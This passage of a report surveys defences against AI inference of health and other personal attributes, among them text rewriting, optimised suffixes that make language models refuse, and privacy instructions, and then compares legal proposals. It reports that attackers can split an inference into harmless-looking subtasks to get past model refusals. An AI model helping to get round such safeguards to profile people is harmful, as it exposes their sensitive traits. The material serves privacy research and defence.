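| Identifiers removed by a Microsoft tool | 61.0% | 0.94 |
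| Rewritten using Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% | 0.76 |
| Rewritten by GRASP, best balance | 26.0% | 0.61 |
| Rewritten by GRASP, most private | 19.5% | 0.42 |

Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh report usefulness scores of 0.815 and 0.683 for the two GRASP versions, but these scores average how much meaning a post keeps with its readability and the absence of invented content. A post that has lost more than half its meaning is of little use to its writer, even if it is readable.

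On 500 harder texts, in which the clues were part of the context, the most private version reduced correct inferences from 78.1% to 33.2%, but its meaning score was only 0.36. Protection also varied by attribute. In the main test, correct guesses about location fell from 47% to 5%, while correct guesses about income fell only from 56% to 54%. Some of the income guesses may have been lucky, since income had only a few categories. The study did not include health status, and the researchers warn that protection is untested for attributes outside the study.

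Rewriting is especially vulnerable to stronger models. When Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh rewarded their rewriting model only for making a weaker model guess wrong, it learned to disguise clues instead of deleting them. The stronger model GLM-5 inferred 43.0% of attributes in the harder texts, compared with 37.7% when the reward also penalised confident wrong guesses. A published post can stay online for years, so a rewrite that works against today's models may fail against later ones.

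*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines rewriting with adding a short string of text to the end of a post. Software chooses the string by trial and error to make a language model refuse to infer anything about the writer. The combination reduced the accuracy of inferences from around 50% to below 5% on openly available models. Finding a string requires access to the model's word probabilities, so only the rewriting works for closed models. The string doesn't remove any clues from the post, so an opponent who deletes it can still use any that the rewriting missed.

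Sometimes the detail that hints at an illness is also the reason for sending the message. Huang and colleagues list requests that suggest irritable bowel syndrome, such as a meal without garlic or onion and a seat near a toilet. A traveller who removes these requests from a message to an airline keeps the illness private but may not get the meal or the seat.

### Models that refuse

The company that runs a language model can also instruct it not to identify people. Wen and Li found that privacy instructions reduced correct identifications from 75.1% to 21.6% in a sample of interviews. Replacing identifying details with false ones had a smaller effect, halving average accuracy. Some models treated the false details as transcription errors.

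The instructions controlled what the models wrote more than what they found. In 37% of the answers that withheld the person's name, the model had already retrieved it in a web search, so someone with access to the search results could find it there. Of all the answers that withheld the name, 58% still described the person's distinguishing details.

Lermen's team doubts that companies can block such uses, because an attacker can split the work into tasks that look harmless, such as summarising, searching and ranking. A request to summarise someone's posts about their week could be a step towards a health inference. The team suggests that websites limit bulk downloads of user data. Its agent cost $1 to $4 per profile, so the price of running a model deters few people.

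### The measures compared

The table shows how far each measure protects against the three threats.

| Measure | Membership | Linkage | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing names | No | Weakly | No |
| k-anonymity | No | For the chosen facts only | No |
| Differential privacy | Yes, if ε is small | Yes, for published results | No |
| Federated learning | Partly, since updates can leak | Mostly, since records stay on the device | No |
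| Scoring on the device | No | No | Only if the score stays there |
| Decoy searches | No | Weakly | Weakly |
| Noise against a classifier | No | Untested | Partly, until someone retrains the classifier |
| Rewriting text | No | Partly | Partly, with a loss of meaning |
| Models that refuse | No | Partly | Partly, if the opponent can't avoid the refusal |

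## Proposals to regulate inferences and their uses

No technical measure reliably stops a company from inferring an illness from data it already holds. Several researchers therefore propose regulating the inference itself or what a company may do with it.

A hypothetical lender that scores loan applicants for depression is a good test of these proposals. The Oxford Internet Institute's *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2018) reports that companies had already used Facebook data to decide who qualified for a loan. Suppose the lender's model is as accurate as the one Eichstaedt and colleagues tested on hospital patients, and 7% of its 10,000 applicants have depression. If the lender sets the threshold to catch half of the applicants with depression, it flags about 350 of them and about 2,250 applicants without depression.

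### Rules on use

Classifying data in advance is unreliable because the meaning of data is "a moving target", as Horvitz and Mulligan put it. A rule about use can instead apply when a company acts on the data. Under such a rule, a lender could hold applicants' social media posts but could not refuse a loan because of a predicted illness. Two reports from the Obama White House favoured this approach.

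Horvitz and Mulligan write that rules on use would need to emphasise rights of access, accuracy and correction. Without access, an applicant may never find out that a score exists. But seeing the score doesn't show the applicant how it was produced, and they concede that even an accomplished programmer with the source code could not describe exactly how a deep learning system works.

Companies often favour rules on use over limits on collection, because they tend to see data as a natural resource to mine. Horvitz and Mulligan would keep limits on collection, arguing that dropping them would presume that collecting data is always good. They also point out that rules about who may see information limit discrimination, since a lender can't hold an illness against someone if it doesn't know about it. Theft is another reason to limit collection, because promises about how data will be used don't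 bind hackers, such as those who took Gravy Analytics' location data.

Rules on use are hard to enforce because the use happens inside the company. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) addresses this by checking whether a model has inferred a proxy, or stand-in, for protected information and whether the proxy influences its decisions. In one of its examples, a model identifies students who need help to graduate on time, and the check is meant to ensure that the model doesn't rely on inferred facts about certain student activities. To check the lender's model this way, an auditor would probably need test data from people known to have depression, which is itself sensitive.

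### The right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, argue that European data protection law gives people control over the data used in an analysis but very little over the conclusions drawn from it. They call inferences "economy class" personal data because people have weaker rights to see, correct or delete them. The EU Court of Justice has since ruled that Article 9 covers sensitive facts that someone could deduce from other data. Those rulings concern whether a company may process such data, but do not require its conclusions to be reasonable.

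The proposed right would apply to "high-risk" inferences. An inference is high-risk if it invades privacy or damages a reputation, or if it is hard to verify and someone uses it for an important decision. The depression score meets both conditions, although one would be enough. Before using such a score at scale, the lender would have to explain:

- why applicants' posts are an acceptable basis for the inference
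- why depression is relevant to a loan, and acceptable as a ground for deciding on one
- whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable

A company would also have to disclose any reliance on proxies for sensitive traits and any counterintuitive link, such as one between clicking behaviour and creditworthiness. The words "at scale" would allow it to develop and test a model first.

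This lender would struggle to meet the third requirement, since about 87% of the people it flags don't have depression. It would also need to show that the model works for Black applicants, because Facebook language predicted depression poorly among Black users. A better model might pass, and the debate would then be about the first two requirements, which are ethical questions. Wachter and Mittelstadt say that companies should not judge by themselves how invasive an inference is, but don't specify who else would take part.

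German rules for credit scoring, which took effect in 2010 and are no longer in force, are a partial precedent. They required companies to make their predictions using scientifically sound methods and relevant, legally obtained data. Companies could not base a prediction on a person's address alone, and had to tell people if they used the address at all.

A rejected applicant could contest the inference by giving the lender further information. If the lender had wrongly recorded that she rents her home, she could prove that she owns it. She couldn't disprove a prediction that she will default within five years, but she could argue that the lender used irrelevant or incomplete data. In either case the lender could keep its decision, because Wachter and Mittelstadt want to preserve companies' freedom to choose whom they deal with.

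To contest a health inference, an applicant without depression might have to show the lender her medical records, a problem that doesn't arise with an inference about home ownership. An applicant who does have depression can't call the score inaccurate and would have to argue that the lender should not have calculated it. For both applicants, the justification given beforehand matters more than the right to contest, provided that a regulator reads it. Companies may also try to withhold the details as trade secrets, which Wachter and Mittelstadt see as a serious obstacle.

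### Predictive privacy

*Predictive privacy: towards an applied ethics of data analytics* (Mühlhoff, 2021) defines a violation of predictive privacy as predicting sensitive information about a person, against their will or without their knowledge, with a model trained on many other people's data. The prediction counts as a violation only if it leads to decisions that affect anyone's well-being or freedom.

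Mühlhoff (2023), in *Predictive privacy: Collective data protection in the context of artificial intelligence and big data*, gives the example of Facebook users who state their sexual orientation. Even a small percentage of the site's more than two billion users would provide millions of examples. Facebook could train a model on them and apply it to everyone else, including people who deliberately left the field blank. *Algorithms that Remember* (2018) similarly argues that people who reveal a rare condition to a model's builder may unintentionally help detect that condition in others.

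Individual consent can't prevent these inferences. A model trained on millions of examples works just as well if one person refuses to share their data, and those who agree are in effect also deciding for strangers. Mühlhoff would therefore accept a person's consent as a legal basis only where the consequences affect no one else.

Washington's law requires a company to get a person's consent before inferring a health condition about them, whatever data trained the model. But a lender could make consent a condition of the loan or treat a refusal as a bad sign, so the requirement gives the least protection to people who badly need the money.

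Mühlhoff also objects to what he calls the "prediction gap", the step from a statistical claim about a group to a decision about one person. A model can support the claim that people who write in a certain way have depression more often than others, but treating one applicant as depressed on that basis is a guess. Under Dwork's differential privacy, an insurer does not breach a smoker's privacy by raising their premiums because of a study of other people. Mühlhoff would consider this a breach if the smoker had not known about the prediction or had not wanted it.

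Under Mühlhoff's standard of predictive privacy, a prediction can be a violation whether it is right or wrong. He gives the example of an applicant who loses a job because of a predicted predisposition to depression. He considers his standard stricter than Wachter and Mittelstadt's right to reasonable inferences, which he says protects people only against inaccurate predictions. This criticism is unfair, since two of their three requirements concern acceptability and relevance. The proposals differ more in timing, since Wachter and Mittelstadt would regulate a model when a company is about to use it widely, while Mühlhoff would start when someone builds it.

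European law largely leaves that stage alone, because a company can train a model on anonymised data, which the GDPR does not cover, and then sell the model. Mühlhoff proposes that:

- companies may process large anonymised datasets only for purposes on an approved list, such as health research or spam filtering
- the same limits apply to the models trained on them, perhaps with registration and approval in advance
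- affected groups can demand information about a model, and have it corrected or deleted if it discriminates

These limits would stop a hospital's depression model from reaching a lender. They would also require a public body to decide which predictions benefit society, and Mühlhoff leaves that list to political debate. His definition is also very broad. It covers ordinary credit scoring, which uses other borrowers' records to predict whether someone will repay, often against that person's wishes, and he offers no clear test for which scores should be allowed.

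### A lender that never mentions depression

The lender could avoid a ban on health scores by training its model to predict missed payments directly from applicants' posts. If people with depression miss more payments, the model may learn to penalise the way they write, without anyone at the company asking about depression. Mühlhoff describes a real lender, ZestFinance, that looked at whether applicants typed in capital letters and how long they took to read the terms. Operators of such systems said they didn't know why some of these signs predicted credit risk.

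A rule against using inferred health data would not apply to this model unless it also covered proxies. The right to reasonable inferences would still apply, because a predicted default is hard to verify and is used to decide who gets a loan. The lender would have to explain why the signs are relevant, which would be difficult if it didn't know. Predictive privacy would also cover the model, since Mühlhoff counts a predicted risk or cost as sensitive if it affects what a person can get.

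| Question | Rule against using health inferences | Right to reasonable inferences | Predictive privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could someone train the depression model? | Yes, if they may collect the data | Yes | Only for an approved purpose |
| Could the lender use a very accurate depression score? | No | Only if it is also relevant and acceptable | No, if applicants object or don't know |
| Does the rule cover a default score that penalises signs of depression? | Only if it covers proxies | Yes | Yes |
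| What could a rejected applicant do? | See the data and correct errors | Contest the inference | Join a collective claim |

### Whether an inference can violate privacy

All three proposals face the objection that people wrong nobody by drawing conclusions from information they are entitled to have. Mainz (2022) defends this view in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* as the Inference Principle, which holds that someone who obtains information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy.

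In one of his examples, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis. Tom knows from a textbook that people on dialysis have kidneys that don't work properly, and concludes that Smith's don't. Smith didn't know that being on dialysis implied this and would rather Tom didn't know, but it is hard to say what Tom did wrong. In another example, a data scientist learns from public data that owners of a certain pickup truck usually vote Republican. He infers the politics of his neighbour, who has often talked to him about owning one.

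Mainz argues that if each step towards a conclusion is legitimate, the conclusion is too. He adds that merely having a thought about someone does not violate their rights, and cites the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who held that nobody violates a man's right to privacy "by simply knowing something about him". Ferguson made a legal version of this argument in his dissent in the Gravy Analytics case.

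The philosophers Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson, whose view Mainz disputes, reply that people give up privacy only over what they intend to reveal. They imagine Annabel, an actress who posts her DNA online to promote research, unaware that it shows a rare disorder she wants to keep secret. A researcher works this out and tells the newspapers. In their view, he wrongs her both by inferring the disorder and by publicising it. They accept the awkward consequence that Sherlock Holmes would infringe Annabel's right to privacy merely by deducing her condition from her stories at a party.

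Mainz finds this too demanding, because if the data scientist knew he couldn't help drawing the inference, he would have to cover his ears whenever his neighbour mentioned the truck. The objection works for people, who can't always control what they notice, but it has little force for a lender, which has to choose to build a model and run it on applicants' posts.

Another reply, from the philosopher Lauritz Munch, is that learning a fact with an X-ray device and learning it by statistical inference do not differ in any way that matters for privacy. Mainz answers that the difference lies in whether the person making the inference obtained the underlying information legitimately. His principle is therefore less useful to companies than it first appears, because it does not excuse inferences from illegitimately obtained data, and he is willing to concede that much of the personal information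 behind real inferences was obtained that way. The lender would have to defend how it got both its training data and the applicants' posts.

Munch and Mainz, in *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, discuss the claim that the right to privacy should expand because one person's disclosures can reveal things about others. Cofone (2026), in *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law*, argues that existing privacy law does not recognise the harm an inference can do to someone who has disclosed nothing new.

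Even if Mainz is right, his principle covers drawing inferences, not acting on them by refusing a loan. He distinguishes racist thoughts from discrimination, which can violate rights. Mühlhoff leaves open whether a prediction that nobody acts on is a violation. The dispute therefore matters most for a company that calculates health scores but only stores them. A government could ban the lender's use of the score without deciding who is right.

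Technology Liberation Front's *The Problem with Paul Ohm's Suggestion to Regulate Inferences to Protect Privacy* (2011) argues that forbidden inferences would be hard to define, and that a ban could conflict with the US First Amendment's protection of speech. The free speech objection is stronger against a ban on drawing or publishing conclusions than against a ban on refusing credit because of them.

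### Judging an inference by its context

Engelmann and Nissenbaum reject the premise that AI can infer "everything from everything". If it were true, a law that protects only sensitive data would either protect nothing or have to be extended to all data. They compare AI developers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. Developers use the data that are easiest to get, such as social media profiles, and assume that these data must reveal traits like political orientation.

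They contrast this with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. It learned from a database to which more than 50,000 biologists had contributed since 1971, so its ground truth rested on decades of theory and measurement. Labels for a trait such as race may instead come from paid workers who look at photographs and settle disagreements by majority vote.

Even if this criticism is correct, a lender can still reject loan applicants based on a bad model. Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept that AI inferences, even if limited, seriously weaken laws that rely only on categories of data.

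They would keep the categories and add other factors, using Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. Under this theory, privacy means an appropriate flow of information, and judging a flow requires knowing five things about it. The table applies these five to a patient's conversation with a doctor and to the lender's score.

| | Conversation with a doctor | Lender's depression score |
|---|---|---|
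| Whom the information is about | Patient | Applicant |
| Who sends it | Patient | Social network or data broker |
| Who receives it | Doctor | Lender |
| Type of information | Symptoms of depression | Predicted depression |
| Condition on which it passes | In confidence, for treatment | Without the applicant's knowledge |

The type of information is similar in both columns, but almost everything else differs. The first flow serves the purpose of medicine, because patients who trust their doctor say what is wrong. Judging the second flow depends on what lending is for. The lender might say that its purpose is to predict repayment and that knowing about depression helps. A critic could reply that credit should also be open to people who are ill, and that applicants would stop writing honestly to friends, or avoid seeking help online, if they could be refused a loan because of it. The theory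 clarifies what the two sides disagree about, but someone still has to decide between them. Engelmann and Nissenbaum acknowledge that some flows have no established norms to judge them by.

Within the health system, HIPAA already regulates health information partly by specifying who may receive it and what they may do with it. Companies such as Clearview AI have defended their practices by saying that they collect only publicly available data, but this defense doesn't address who receives the data or on what terms.

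The legal category of sensitive data is therefore worth keeping, but it isn't enough on its own. Solove would replace it with rules based on harm and risk. Under contextual integrity, legislators would instead specify the recipient and the purpose as well as the type of data. The law could then let a pharmacy use a customer's purchases to warn of a dangerous combination of medicines, but bar a lender from using them to infer an illness. Washington's act partly follows this approach, because its coverage of ordinary purchases depends on how a company uses them, but its financial exemptions may mean that it doesn't apply to the lender.
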